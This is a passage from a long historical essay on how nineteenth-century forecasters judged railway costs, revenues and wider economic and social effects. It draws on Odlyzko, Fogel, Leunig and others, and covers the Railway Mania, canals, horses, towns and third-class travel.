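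Dionysius Lardner, the science writer who doubted the direct Atlantic steamship, encouraged this optimism. In December 1835 he advised railway investors to assume twice the coach traffic. By June 1836 he was recommending three times, and in August he told a scientific meeting in Bristol that "the law of increase was fourfold". Others at the meeting objected that he had too little data. A week later the directors of the Hull and Selby Railway put the figure in a printed report to reassure shareholders. George Porter, the government's chief compiler of trade statistics, published much the same claim in 1838 and was still repeating it in 1851. Lardner compared railway passengers only with coach passengers, although many people on the trains had previously walked or gone by cart. His fourfold figure was also for passenger numbers rather than revenue.

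### Why the method failed in the Railway Mania

Cost estimates were again too low, though by less. Promoters in the 1840s estimated about £20,000 a mile, but the lines cost more than £30,000. Part of the difference arose because so many companies were building at once, which raised the price of land, labour and iron. The estimates also left out necessities such as stations, sidings, signals and sometimes the trains. The earliest railways had been bare tracks on which other people ran their own wagons, and promoters used that precedent to keep such items out of the figures they gave Parliament.

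This time revenue fell short as well. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, gives the East Anglian Railway as an extreme example. Its promoters told Parliament in 1845 that 87 miles of line would cost £764,400 and bring in £93,074 a year in revenue, for a return of 7.7 percent after running costs. By the end of 1848 they had built 68 miles for £1,247,382, and even in 1855 revenue was only £46,694. If running costs had taken the share of revenue the promoters had forecast, the return would have been about 2.4 percent.

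Victorians often blamed the railways' poor results on fraud, and George Hudson, the most powerful railway chairman of the day, had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko argues that false accounts hid the poor results for a while but did not cause them. Construction remained just as expensive after the crash, when shareholders and auditors were watching closely.

He thinks the main reason for the missing revenue was double counting, in which forecasters credited the same passengers or goods to several competing or connecting lines. Suppose 1,000 people a week travel by coach between two towns, and three companies each plan a railway on that route. Each company's traffic taker counts the same 1,000 people, doubles the number to 2,000 and multiplies by a five-shilling fare, which gives £500 a week. The three forecasts total £1,500 a week, but even if traffic does double,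 passengers will spend only £500, or about £167 per line if the companies share it equally.

Committees often asked traffic takers whether they had allowed for rival schemes, and the traffic takers usually said no. Nobody had the job of adding the forecasts together. The promoters of the York and North Midland's branch to Harrogate, for example, expected it to earn £20,000 a year, but it earned £10,557. A committee of shareholders blamed the shortfall on the two other railways that had since reached the town.

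In the 1830s the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that the Great Western and the London and Southampton railways could not both be profitable, but both were. He was probably thinking of passengers going from London to the far south-west, who would have to choose between the two lines, but most passengers turned out to be going somewhere much nearer.

Promoters generally shared Mill's view of the traffic. Odlyzko, in *The Forgotten Discovery of Gravity Models and the Inefficiency of Early Railway Networks*, says they expected most revenue to come from travel between the cities at either end of a line. They therefore favoured "direct" lines that bypassed the towns in between, and built branches to bring in passengers for the long journey. But the average trip was only 13 to 15 miles. The directors of the Grand Junction Railway noticed the pattern within weeks of opening in 1837, and told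 shareholders "how exaggerated were the estimates of the Manchester business". They were opposing a rival direct line at the time, and people seem to have forgotten the observation once the threat had passed.

In 1846 the Belgian engineer Henri-Guillaume Desart found a mathematical rule for this, using ticket data from his country's state railways. In modern notation, the number of trips between two towns is roughly

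trips ∝ (population of first town × population of second town) ÷ distance^α

For distances above 11 kilometres, Desart's figures fit an α of about 2.25. Odlyzko works through a simpler case with α equal to 2, in which two cities of 100,000 people are 250 miles apart and two towns of 25,000 lie between them, each 100 miles from the nearer city. If fares rise with distance, travel between the cities provides less than a third of the revenue, so a direct line that misses the towns gives up most of the business. Oddly, Desart used his data to argue for a direct line from Brussels to Ghent.

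Short journeys also complicate the argument that rival forecasters counted the same passengers twice. Campbell and Turner used timetables to work out how much further passengers would have had to travel without a given stretch of line. In 1850 the next-best route, where there was one, typically added only 11 percent to a journey of more than 100 miles, but it made a journey of under ten miles more than ten times as long. Most local passengers therefore had no real choice of railway, and rival forecasters had less reason to claim the same ones. Falling fares must explain some of the shortfall in revenue, since passengers paid an average of 1.5 pence a mile by 1848, while the traffic takers had usually assumed two. Double counting certainly happened, but nobody has measured how much of the shortfall it explains.

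In 1846 Parliament stopped requiring traffic evidence because the hearings took too much time, and from 1847 promoters did without traffic takers. Odlyzko suspects, on evidence he admits is weak, that some promoters were glad to stop using them. The lines that Parliament sanctioned in 1845 had forecast profits of £2.85 million on a capital of £40.9 million, a return of 7 percent, when many shareholders were hoping for 10.

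### Four figures for 1851

Adding up the whole industry shows how far expectations had drifted from the road traffic on which the method relied:

| Railway revenue for about 1851 | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| The 1830s method, without double counting | About £9 million |
| Traffic takers' forecasts, added together | About £24 million |
| What investors' hopes implied | £30 million to £60 million |
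| Actual receipts | £14.4 million |

The first figure is Odlyzko's reconstruction. Porter had used tax records to estimate that coach passengers travelled 358 million miles in 1834. Odlyzko doubles that and assumes a fare of two pence a mile, which gives just under £6 million. Including Scotland, which Porter left out, would raise the figure, but the planned railways covered only about half the length of the main roads, so Odlyzko keeps it at £6 million. Goods add about £3 million if they bring in the same share of revenue as in 1845.

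The second figure applies the revenue forecasts of 1845 to all 8,000 or so miles that Parliament authorised from 1844 to 1846. That comes to £18 million, and the older lines were already earning £6 million. The third figure starts from the £200 million to £400 million that investors expected the country to have spent on railways by about 1850. A 10 percent dividend on that sum requires £20 million to £40 million of profit. If running costs take a third of revenue, the railways need £30 million to £60 million of revenue to make that profit.

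Companies had built only about half of the 8,000 miles by the end of 1850, so the £24 million is not quite comparable with the actual receipts. Odlyzko therefore considers only the new lines that opened. These should have earned about £9.1 million a year but earned at most £6 million, a shortfall of at least a third.

The £9 million estimate was also too low, by more than a third. Passengers spent £7.6 million in 1851, a total raised somewhat by the Great Exhibition in London. Goods brought in £6.9 million, more than twice the estimate, because the economy was growing and the method made no allowance for growth. Correcting the double counting would have given investors a useful warning, but the forecast would still have been poor.

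Someone in 1845 could have done a similar calculation from toll receipts, which Charles Maclaren, editor of the *Scotsman*, had used in 1829 to estimate how much traffic the roads carried. By the 1840s turnpike trusts were collecting about £1.5 million a year, probably 10 to 15 percent of what road carriers earned. Commercial road transport in Britain was therefore worth at most about £15 million a year, and railway promoters were offering to carry that traffic at much lower prices.

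### Critics outside the companies

The best-known critics of the Mania worried mostly that railway building would demand too much capital. James Wilson, who founded *The Economist* and wrote most of it, estimated in October 1845 that Britain saved about £60 million a year for all new investment. If railways tried to take more than their share, he argued, wages, prices and interest rates would rise as they had during the wars with Napoleon. His economics was sound, but he did not expect the finished lines to lose money. He wrote that it was hard to say where a railway "might not ultimately be profitable". In November, with share prices perhaps 10 to 15 percent below their peak, he advised owners of established lines to hold on. By the end of 1849 prices were more than 60 percent below the peak. Wilson later liked to recall that his warnings had "saved several men their fortunes", and they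 may have kept some readers out of the new schemes.

*The Era*, a small weekly for pub owners, did better. In the early 1840s it told discouraged railway shareholders that good times were coming. When they came, it warned of a bubble before *The Times* or *The Economist* did, and predicted ruin for the new schemes. It was right both when it was optimistic and when it was pessimistic, which is more impressive than constant pessimism would have been. But it gave no figures to support its opinion, and few investors seem to have listened.

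John Ramsay McCulloch, the most prominent British economist of the decade, was more consistently pessimistic. From 1832 he had argued that railways would help the country but disappoint their shareholders. The lines of the 1830s did better than he expected. In mid-1846 he wrote that a large proportion of the schemes then before Parliament could "hardly fail of being ruinous to their projectors". He was right and, if anything, understated the losses, because the old lines suffered along with the new ones. He too had no calculation to support his claim, so it is hard to tell whether he understood the Mania or had simply held the same view until it proved correct.

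Lardner did have a calculation. By 1846 he was living in Paris after a scandal over an elopement, and in October he published an unsigned survey of railways in the *Edinburgh Review*. It corrected several common mistakes. He expected the new lines to cost about £30,000 a mile, whatever the engineers promised, and he was nearly right. He also pointed out that most passengers travelled only short distances. He then considered the 9,000 miles of railway that Parliament had by then authorised. Existing lines needed £3,000 of revenue a mile to pay about 5 percent, so

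9,000 miles × £3,000 = £27 million a year

The 2,000 miles already open carried nearly 34 million passengers a year. To carry as many passengers per mile, the full network would need 153 million. Lardner remarked that the subject "opens many curious and interesting views" but did not pursue it.

The writer who devised the fourfold rule never told his readers that the public would not spend £27 million, though the figure was more than four times what railways had earned in 1845. His passage on the figure, on the twentieth page of a 53-page article, was the best evidence against the optimism his rule encouraged. Among the British reviewers whose work Odlyzko has read, only one seems to have noticed the passage, and he reprinted it without comment. At least two American writers did understand it. Average revenue per mile fell from £3,470 in 1845 to £2,080 in 1850.

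### Morrison's projection

James Morrison, a member of Parliament who had made a fortune in the wholesale cloth trade, published a pamphlet in 1846 arguing that the railways should eventually pass to the state. He compared their profits with the interest on the national debt, about £28 million a year. He was satisfied that in "some 20 or 30 years" the profits would amount to a large proportion of that sum, and thought they might equal or surpass it. To equal it, the railways would need £560 million of capital earning 5 percent, and Britain had so far spent about £70 million.

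Railway capital reached £560 million in 1872, after 26 years, and profits reached £28 million in 1875, after 29 years. The return in those years was between 4.4 and 4.8 percent.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because Morrison did not work out either figure from railway traffic. He took the £28 million from the government's accounts and divided it by 5 percent to get £560 million. His wording was also loose, since profits of £20 million in 1870 would have counted as a large proportion of the debt interest. Railway capital had to grow by about 7 to 11 percent a year to rise from £70 million to £560 million in 20 to 30 years. The actual rate was a little over 8 percent.

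*The Times* made a similar but much less accurate forecast in March 1846. It imagined a railway system with a capital of £1,000 million and an income of £50 million in thirty years. The capital took 44 years to reach that level, and the income did not reach its figure until shortly before the First World War. When several people publish round numbers about the distant future, one may well come close by chance.

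However, Morrison was optimistic because he expected traffic to keep growing, a reason the traffic takers lacked. He wrote of the "steadily progressive and apparently boundless increase of business on almost every line" at a time when most people expected a new railway's traffic to jump once and then stay level. He had made the same point in Parliament ten years earlier. He also expected a return of about 5 percent when shareholders were talking of 10. Luck probably explains how closely the dates matched, but not why he was right about growth and the modest return.

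He was much less perceptive about the near future. Investors expected profits on the scale of his £28 million by about 1851, and he did not point out the difference. As late as 1847 he warned Parliament that railways would make too much money and draw capital away from manufacturers.

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic takers, 1836: revenue of six lines | Right | About 24 percent too high in 1843 | Late, by two years or more | Shareholders: right, though they gained far less than promised |
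| Traffic takers, 1844–46: revenue of new lines | Right | At least 50 percent too high in 1850 | Several years late | Shareholders: mostly wrong |
| *The Economist*, 1845: sound lines will pay if the country builds them slowly | Wrong for most new lines | No amount given | No date given | Shareholders in established lines: wrong |
| McCulloch, 1846: many new schemes will ruin their backers | Right | Too mild | No date given | The country gains and shareholders lose: right |
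| Lardner, 1846: new lines will cost £30,000 a mile | Right | Nearly right | Right | Not stated |
| Morrison, 1846: profits may reach £28 million | Right | Right | Right | Owners of the railways, at about 5 percent: right |

### Were investors deluded?

Odlyzko calls the Mania a "collective hallucination" and argues that investors could have found the truth in their newspapers. They knew that the lines of the 1830s had cost about twice the estimate and were paying about half the promised dividend. Together these facts imply that revenue had been close to the forecast, so it could not have exceeded "the most sanguine expectations". The press also reported average journey lengths and Lardner's survey. Few people put the information together, and investment in construction continued for years.

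Campbell and Turner are kinder, though mainly to the managers. They compare the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. In 1843 the London and South Western had the only railway between London and Southampton, a journey of 80 miles. By 1850 a passenger could make most of the journey on the Great Western and travel only eight miles further. A company that refused to build would have lost traffic to those that did. In 1850 the companies with larger networks earned higher returns on capital, which suggests that expansion was the better choice. But the comparison covers only 17 companies, and profitable companies may have found it easier to grow.

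Railway share prices began to fall in October 1845, once the number of new schemes had become obvious, while dividends kept rising until 1847. One interpretation is that shareholders had started to foresee the damage two years before it appeared in the accounts. If so, they do not appear to have been deluded. Shareholders could also react quickly to bad news. In August 1846 the chairman of the London and North Western told a meeting that, in his personal opinion, its 10 percent dividend could not last. Within about a day the shares fell from around £235 to £223.

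But the fall in prices lasted more than four years. If investors had understood in 1845 what the new lines would earn, most of the loss should have come then. Instead they seem to have learned gradually, as each set of results disappointed them. The prisoner's dilemma is also a better explanation for the behaviour of companies that already had a line to defend than for that of the public, who were under no such pressure to subscribe to new ones.

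Odlyzko's argument also has a weakness. He believes investors should have trusted the traffic takers' method because it had worked in the 1830s, and should have seen that it could not justify more than about £9 million of revenue. But an investor who rejected that limit because the economy was growing would have been right. Even with that growth, the railways could not have supported a 10 percent dividend. Receipts of £14.4 million, less 40 percent for running costs, leave about £8.6 million, which is a 3.5 percent return on the £246 million of capital the railways had absorbed by 1850.

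## Railways and the economy: trade, towns, canals and horses

A railway could disappoint its shareholders and still make the country richer, as the economist John Ramsay McCulloch had argued since 1832. Many of the gains and losses affected people other than shareholders, such as merchants, canal owners, innkeepers, horse dealers and residents of towns with or without a station. Many forecasters stood to gain or lose from these effects themselves.

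### A third off the price of carriage

On October 29, 1824, the committee behind the Liverpool and Manchester Railway published its prospectus. The committee had 26 members and was chaired by Charles Lawrence, according to Grace's Guide. It promised to move goods between the two towns in four or five hours and to cut merchants' carriage bills by at least a third. Many of the promoters were merchants who paid these bills themselves, so they stood to gain from cheaper carriage as well as from dividends. According to Samuel Smiles, George Stephenson's biographer, the existing canal routes were 50 to 56 miles long, slow, expensive and overloaded.

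Sir John Newport, who supported the line in Parliament, told the Commons on March 2, 1825, that he had no connection with any canal or railway company and that growing commerce needed better transport, according to Hansard. Another supporter, General Isaac Gascoyne, moved the third reading in April 1826. He was the member for Liverpool and spoke for constituents who had petitioned for the bill.

The committee's forecast was accurate. Figures from the line's early years, reproduced on The Peel Web, put the rate at 10 shillings a ton by rail, down from 15 shillings by canal, a cut of exactly a third. The journey took two hours, less than half the time promised. The promoters had the advantage of forecasting a price they would set themselves, on a route whose existing rates they knew.

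The canal companies responded by cutting their rates by 30 percent, which would bring 15 shillings down to 10s 6d, so even merchants who never used the railway got most of the benefit. But a company that can cut its prices that much and stay in business has probably been charging well above its costs. To that extent, cheaper transport moved money from canal shareholders to merchants without making the country richer.

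### Coaches, inns and canals

Thomas Gray, an Englishman with no railway company to promote, campaigned through the 1820s for a national network of steam railways. In the title of the fifth edition of his book, published in 1825, he promised that railways would "supersede the necessity of horses in all public vehicles" and declared them superior to turnpike roads, canals and coastal ships. The *Quarterly Review* dismissed predictions that railways would replace canals, wagons, stagecoaches and post-chaises as "visionary schemes unworthy of notice".

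Sir Isaac Coffin, a retired admiral and MP for Ilchester in Somerset, took the threat from railways seriously. In the April 1826 debate, which Hansard reports, he asked what would become of people who had lent money to turnpike roads, and of coachmakers, harness-makers, coachmen, innkeepers and horse breeders. The Commons passed the bill by 88 votes to 41.

Coffin was right about the coaches. Within about two years of the line's opening, all but one of the Liverpool and Manchester coaches had stopped running, and the remaining one mostly carried parcels. Shortly before the North Union Railway opened in Lancashire in 1838, The Guardian reported that the contractors supplying horses for the London mail between Shrewsbury and Holyhead had received notice that their contracts would end. The last mail coach left London in 1846. Wealthier travellers had often preferred posting, which meant hiring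 a private carriage and changing horses at inns. Leunig cites evidence that people had travelled almost as many miles by posting as by coach, and that the number of post horses fell rapidly once trains were running.

Turnpike trusts lost their toll income too, and the last of them closed in 1895. Inns on the old coaching roads lost trade while new hotels opened near the stations. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect for the whole country, so Coffin's forecast for innkeepers can be judged only on its direction, not its size.

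Canals declined much more slowly. They carried about 36 million tons in 1888 and, according to Shaw-Taylor and You, about 40 million in 1911, when railways carried 520 million. Canals kept their traffic, but railways took nearly all of the growth in freight. Coastal ships also remained competitive, carrying most of London's coal until the late 1860s.

Coach owners and canal companies responded differently to railway competition because they spent their money on different things. A coach owner's main expenses were fodder, wages and replacement horses. If he lost his passengers, he could cut these expenses by selling the horses within weeks. A canal company had spent most of its money digging the channel, which it could neither sell nor move, so it was better off staying open as long as tolls covered maintenance. Canal shareholders could therefore lose most of their income while customers kept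 using the boats at lower prices. By about 1870 railway companies controlled roughly a third of the canal network, which further reduced competition.

### Why the horses multiplied

In the 1820s it seemed reasonable to expect that railways would make horses redundant, because canals had already cut the number of horses needed to move goods, and locomotives needed none. *Remarks on the Proposed Railway Between Birmingham and London* said that one horse could move twenty times as much on a canal as on a road. On some days, 150 horses and boats brought in goods on the Birmingham Canal that would have needed 3,000 horses and 1,000 wagons by road.

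In the 1830s, the science writer Dionysius Lardner repeated a calculation of how many more people Britain could feed if steam engines replaced horses in transport. It assumed that more than a million horses did this work and that each needed as much land as would feed eight people. Replacing them all would free enough land to feed another eight million people. The United Kingdom then had about 24 million people, so this would have raised the country's capacity to feed itself by a third.

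But the number of horses increased. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), puts the peak at 3.25 million working horses in 1901, seventy years after the first intercity railway opened. Trains had taken over long journeys, but horses still had to carry passengers and goods to and from stations. The historian F. M. L. Thompson compared railways without carts and carriages to stranded whales.

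An invented example shows how a railway can destroy most of the old work for horses and still leave more work than before. Suppose that wagons carry 100 tons a day between two towns 60 miles apart. When a railway opens, carts are needed for only two miles at each end, or four miles in all:

- Before the railway: 100 tons × 60 miles = 6,000 ton-miles a day by horse.
- After it, with the same traffic: 100 tons × 4 miles = 400 ton-miles.
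- After it, with twenty times the traffic: 2,000 tons × 4 miles = 8,000 ton-miles.

If a railway cuts the distance that horses haul each load to a fifteenth of the old road distance, fourteen out of every fifteen horses lose their work at first. If traffic then grows more than fifteenfold, the horses have more work than before. Passenger traffic did grow that much. Shaw-Taylor and You report that rail passenger journeys rose from about 20 million a year in the early 1840s to nearly 1,300 million in 1911. Many passengers walked to the station, but others took a cab or a horse-drawn omnibus. Goods that had once travelled by canal, or had not travelled at all, now needed carts too.

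Like Lardner's forecast, the comparison with the Birmingham Canal wrongly assumed a fixed amount of traffic. The canal had not put 2,850 horses out of work, because merchants would never have sent so much freight by road.

Some kinds of horse did become scarcer. In the early 1850s General Wyndham complained to the Commons that taxes on coaches had discouraged posting and so reduced the supply of horses fit for the army. But horse breeders as a group did well for decades after Coffin worried about them. Railway companies came to own many horses, which they used to shunt wagons and deliver parcels. British Railways still had about 9,000 when the government created it in 1948, and the last one retired in 1967.

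Electric trams and the petrol engine ended the long growth in horse use because they could replace horses on the short journeys that railways had multiplied. London's largest omnibus company ran its last horse bus in 1911. By 1924, according to Clark, fewer than two million working horses remained. Gray's forecast for public vehicles came true more than eighty years after he made it, mostly through machines he had not imagined.

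### Which towns grew

In 1835 a writer in *John Bull*, a Tory Sunday newspaper, warned that railways would "drain the provinces of all their resources". The experience of canals suggested otherwise. *Remarks on the Proposed Railway Between Birmingham and London* observed that Birmingham, Manchester and Leeds had more than doubled in population since canals reached them. This was weak evidence, since their industries would have attracted some of those people anyway.

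The effect of railways on growth is hard to measure because companies built lines to places that were already growing. In *Railways, divergence, and structural change in 19th century England and Wales*, Bogart, You and colleagues (2022) divided the two countries into 9,489 small areas and worked out the cheapest routes an engineer could have taken between the large towns. Some villages lay on these routes only because of the terrain, so their growth is a better guide to the effect of a railway than the growth of towns that companies had chosen to serve.

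The population of an area with a station by 1851 grew an extra 0.87 percent a year over the next forty years, which made it about 41 percent larger by 1891 than it would otherwise have been. The share of the area's men working in agriculture had fallen by an additional 12 percentage points by 1881. But a station had almost no effect on population in the areas that were most thinly populated in 1801. Places 3 to 15 kilometres from a station grew more slowly than those more than 20 kilometres away, because they were close enough to lose people and trade to the station but too far away to benefit from it.

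The forecast in *John Bull* was therefore wrong about provincial towns but partly right about the countryside. The urban population of England and Wales rose from 9.7 million in 1851 to 21.6 million in 1891, while the rural population fell from 8.2 million to 7.4 million. Bogart and colleagues estimate that the most populous 5 percent of areas increased their share of the population from 55.4 to 67.6 percent, and that this share would have reached about 62.4 percent without railways. On this estimate, railways account for just over 40 percent of the shift, so most of it would have happened without them.

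Few people could have predicted which places would gain most from the railways. In 1840 Cardiff shipped 166,000 tons of coal, about a third as much as Swansea. A railway then connected it to the coal valleys, and in 1874 it shipped 3.8 million tons, five times as much as Swansea. The population of the Rhondda valley grew from about 1,500 in 1831 to more than 150,000 in 1911.

Politicians had a poor sense of which towns mattered. In 1847 Sir Robert Peel, the former prime minister, praised the Trent Valley Railway for following a direct line that bypassed Birmingham. Odlyzko (2016) argues in *The early British railway system, the Casson counterfactual* that a central planner of the 1840s would have built more such lines. In 1852 the engineer John Hawkshaw likewise said that government planning would have produced "rigid unbending straight lines" and left towns with worse service.

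The important forecast for London was about where people would live. Charles Pearson, solicitor to the City of London, told a royal commission in 1846 that the poor man was "chained to the spot" because he had no time to walk a long way to work and no money to ride. Pearson proposed a central station and cheap trains so that working families could live outside the city. He was promoting his own scheme, and he later became a leading advocate of the first underground railway.

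Heblich, Redding and Sturm (2020) report in *The Making of the Modern Metropolis* that about 130,000 people lived in the City of London, the historic centre, in 1831. By 1921 fewer than 14,000 did, although the number who spent the day there had more than doubled. A horse omnibus went at about six miles an hour and a train at 21, so a commuter could travel three and a half times as far in an hour, and the area within an hour of the centre became about twelve times as large. Pearson was right that people would move out, but most of the people he had in mind did so later than he expected. Clerks and shopkeepers moved first, and cheap workmen's trains became widespread only after an Act of 1883.

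The railways' effect on London's population is much less certain. Heblich and colleagues used records of where people lived and worked in 1921 to estimate how far travel time discouraged commuting, and then removed the railways from their model. Greater London loses 13.7 percent of its population if the amount of floor space is fixed and crowding brings no advantages. The loss rises to 51.5 percent if builders respond to demand and people become more productive when they work close together. Many of these people would have lived elsewhere in Britain, so London's gain overstates the national one.

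### How much richer?

Abraham Lincoln made one of the more careful American forecasts in March 1832, while running for the Illinois legislature. He told voters that no other improvement could equal the railway in usefulness, because neither low water nor frost would interrupt trade. But the likely cost of $290,000 alarmed him, and he recommended improving the local river instead. Economists have since debated how well such waterways would have substituted for railways.

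Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) estimated what it would have cost to move the farm produce of 1890 by water and wagon. To account for the frost Lincoln had mentioned, he added the cost of holding larger stocks through the winter. He also assumed that farmers would have abandoned land more than about 40 miles from navigable water, so he counted the value of that land as lost. His total came to 2.7 percent of national income.

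Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, replaced the 40-mile limit with market access. In simplified form, a county's market access is

sum over all other counties of (population ÷ trade cost^θ)

The trade cost is the price of goods on arrival divided by their price at the farm, and θ measures how sharply trade falls as that cost rises. They estimated θ at about 8. If freight adds 20 percent to the price of grain, a distant city counts for 23 percent of its population. If freight adds only 10 percent, the city counts for 47 percent, so halving the freight charge roughly doubles the city's weight.

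They then compared changes in market access with changes in the price of farmland. Workers and capital can leave a county that becomes hard to reach, but land cannot, so in their model the loss lowers the value of the land. They estimated that without railways, American farmland in 1890 would have been worth 60 percent less. Expressed as an annual sum, that loss is 3.2 percent of national income, which is close to Fogel's figure, but they found that extra canals would have done little to reduce it.

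Hornbeck and Rotemberg reached much larger figures because they dropped the assumption, shared by Fogel and by Donaldson and Hornbeck, that the economy was efficient. In an efficient economy, the last dollar a factory spends on labour and materials produces just a dollar's worth of goods, so expansion by itself adds nothing. But manufacturers in the average American county spent only about 80 cents on inputs for each dollar of sales. A mill that spends $80,000 and sells goods for $100,000 produces a surplus of $20,000. If better transport lets it double in size, the surplus rises to $40,000 without the mill becoming more efficient. When Hornbeck and Rotemberg assumed that fewer immigrants would have come without railways, most of the estimated loss came from the absence of factories and workers.

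Gary Hawke estimated in 1970 that replacing the railways of 1865 would have cost 6 to 11 percent of the national income of England and Wales. Both his freight and passenger figures have problems. According to Shaw-Taylor and You, he took the cost of canal carriage from two atypical canals that had been difficult to build and run. He also assumed that first-class passengers would each have paid two shillings a mile for posting, but Leunig showed that this was the price of the whole carriage, which could hold three or four people. Leunig's figure of ten pence a mile cuts the saving on first-class fares from £33.5 million to £14 million.

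Leunig added the value of travellers' time, which Hawke had left out. He estimates the benefit to passengers alone at 5 percent of national income in 1865 and 14 percent in 1912, with time savings making up 10 of those 14 points. Leunig points out that time saved on leisure journeys makes people better off without appearing in national income. The accuracy of a forecast that railways would increase national wealth could therefore depend on whether wealth includes leisure time.

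| Estimate | Place and year | What it counts | Share of national income or productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogel | United States, 1890 | Carriage of farm produce and abandoned land | 2.7% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | United States, 1890 | Lost value of farmland | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | United States, 1890 | Lost output as well as Fogel's transport costs | 8.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, smaller population | United States, 1890 | Lost output with fewer immigrants | 27% |
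| Hawke | England and Wales, 1865 | Goods and passengers, without time | 6–11% |
| Leunig | England and Wales, 1865 | Passengers only, with time | 5% |
| Leunig | England and Wales, 1912 | Passengers only, with time | 14% |

These figures disagree mainly because they measure different things. Leunig's estimates also fall, from 5 percent to about 3 and from 14 percent to 6, after allowing for journeys that people would not have made without trains. The American estimates for the same year differ tenfold, so a forecast of either a 5 or a 20 percent gain by 1890 would have been about right. Lardner's extra third is above the whole range, and it depended on the number of horses falling, which never happened.

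All these estimates compare the actual railways with none, but Britain could have built a better network. The historian Mark Casson designed one of 13,000 miles that he thought could have done the work of the 20,000 miles in use in 1914. Odlyzko calculates that it would have saved construction costs equal to about 15 percent of one year's national income. Leunig estimates that the actual railways gave passengers a benefit worth 6 percent of national income in 1912 alone, so even a very wasteful network could greatly benefit the public.

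| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool and Manchester committee, 1824: goods at least a third cheaper | Right | Right | Right, soon after opening | Merchants: right |
| Gray, 1825: no more horses in public vehicles | Right for long journeys, wrong for short ones | Far too high for railways | No date given | Travellers: right |
| *Quarterly Review*, 1825: railways will not replace canals or coaches | Right for canals, wrong for coaches | No amount given | No date given | Not stated |
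| Coffin, 1826: the road trades face ruin | Right for coaching, wrong for horse breeding | No amount given | No date given | Losers: mostly right |
| Lincoln, 1832: railways will serve trade better than rivers | Right | No amount given | No date given | Places far from one another: right |
| Lardner, 1830s: land freed from horses could feed eight million | Wrong | Wrong | No date given | People in need of food: wrong |
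| *John Bull*, 1835: railways will drain the provinces | Right for villages, wrong for towns | Too strong | No date given | Provincial losers: right only in the countryside |
| Pearson, 1846: City workers will live outside London | Right | No amount given | Decades late for the poor | Working families: right, but after the middle class |

The estimates agree better about who gained. Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculate that American railways returned 48 percent a year to society on the capital invested, and that the companies kept only 7 percent of that return. Miller concludes that British customers gained more than shareholders. In 1865 third-class passengers in England and Wales paid £4.6 million in fares for journeys most would otherwise have walked, and saved time worth £10.6 million. They accounted for about four-fifths of all the hours saved.

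Lardner estimated that the time railway travellers saved in 1848 was worth just £400,000. He assumed that every passenger would otherwise have gone by coach, at 7.5 miles an hour, which gave 16 million hours saved. If he had assumed that they would all have walked, the same calculation would have given about 61 million hours.

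## Railways, social class and relations between nations in Europe

Third-class passengers gained most of the time that British railways saved. Long before anyone calculated this, some observers had welcomed the prospect of poor people travelling quickly, while others were alarmed by it. Forecasters also disagreed about how fast travel would affect relations between nations. Some expected it to end war, but others were already working out how to move an army by train.

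### Arnold, Wellington and the travelling poor

Thomas Arnold, the headmaster of Rugby School, watched a train pass on the new London and Birmingham line and rejoiced that "feudality is gone for ever". The remark is a recollection, printed by his former pupil Arthur Stanley in a biography in 1844, two years after Arnold's death. Arnold did not explain his reasoning. He may have been thinking that Parliament could now force a duke to sell land to a company of merchants, or that a duke travelled no faster by train than anyone else.

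The dukes profited from railways for a generation. Companies paid them for land, and trains carried coal from their mines and visitors to their seaside resorts. In the 1870s fewer than 7,000 people still owned about four-fifths of the land in the British Isles, and in 1886 great landowners largely owned 69 of 261 provincial towns. Their decline began in earnest when railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe. The price of a quarter of wheat (eight bushels) in England fell from about 57 shillings in 1877 to 23 shillings in 1894, and farm rents fell too. Many of the trains that hurt English landlords ran across the American prairies. Arnold was right to expect a decline, but he was about forty years early.

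The Duke of Wellington supposedly complained that railways would encourage the lower classes to move about. Writers usually repeat this without citing a date, letter or speech, and the wording varies, so it is not fair to count it as his forecast. There is more evidence that he disliked trains, but for other reasons. Scientific American's *The Duke of Wellington and Railroads* repeats a claim that he avoided them until 1843, partly because he had seen one kill William Huskisson at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line. He also met hostility from the poor that day. According to accounts collected by Songs from the Age of Steam, people beside the track threw filth at the guests, and the crowd in Manchester hissed and shouted against the Corn Laws, which kept bread expensive.

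Whatever Wellington said, others feared that trains would "carry the riot of the town into the sylvan retreat" and upset the social order of the countryside, a belief Murdoch describes in *Eisenbahn/Kultur* (2004). But soldiers could also travel by train. In 1844 Sir Willoughby Gordon, the army's quartermaster-general, told a parliamentary committee that a battalion could go from London to Manchester in nine hours by train, compared with 17 days on foot. In the disturbances of the 1840s, faster movement probably helped the government more than the protesters, who mostly gathered near home.

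At first railway companies did little to attract poor passengers. The engineer Robert Stephenson told a committee in 1839 that the labouring classes had not yet benefited from railways as they ought to. According to an extract from the *Annual Register* in The Peel Web's *Railways provide easier travel for the working classes*, most companies took third-class passengers on the same trains as everyone else, but the Great Western and the London and South Western sent them only with heavy goods. On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western goods train ran into a landslip at Sonning, near Reading, and killed several labourers riding in low-sided open wagons.

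The Railway Regulation Act of 1844, which William Gladstone steered through Parliament, required new lines to run a daily train at a penny a mile. The train had to stop at every station and have seats and protection from the weather. By the end of the 1840s about half of all passengers travelled third class, and by 1875 more than three-quarters did.

Excursion trains gave many poor people their first long journey. In July 1841 Thomas Cook, a temperance campaigner, took about 500 people from Leicester to a rally in Loughborough for a shilling each. Ten years later the Great Exhibition in London received six million visits, many of them from working people who had paid into travel clubs for months. The authorities, including Wellington, had prepared for disorder, but the crowds were peaceful. Nervous observers had correctly forecast that the poor would travel more, but the political danger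 they feared did not follow.

### Wordsworth and the Windermere line

William Wordsworth, the Poet Laureate, feared for the scenery and quiet of the Lake District rather than for public order. In 1844 promoters proposed a branch line from Kendal to Windermere, a few miles from his home. His sonnet against the line appeared in the *Morning Post* on October 16, according to an Open University record. He also wrote to Gladstone, then president of the Board of Trade, and sent the newspaper two long letters in December. Victorian Calendar's *Not in my Lake District* (2011) dates the first of these to December 11 and connects that letter with the new law on cheap trains.

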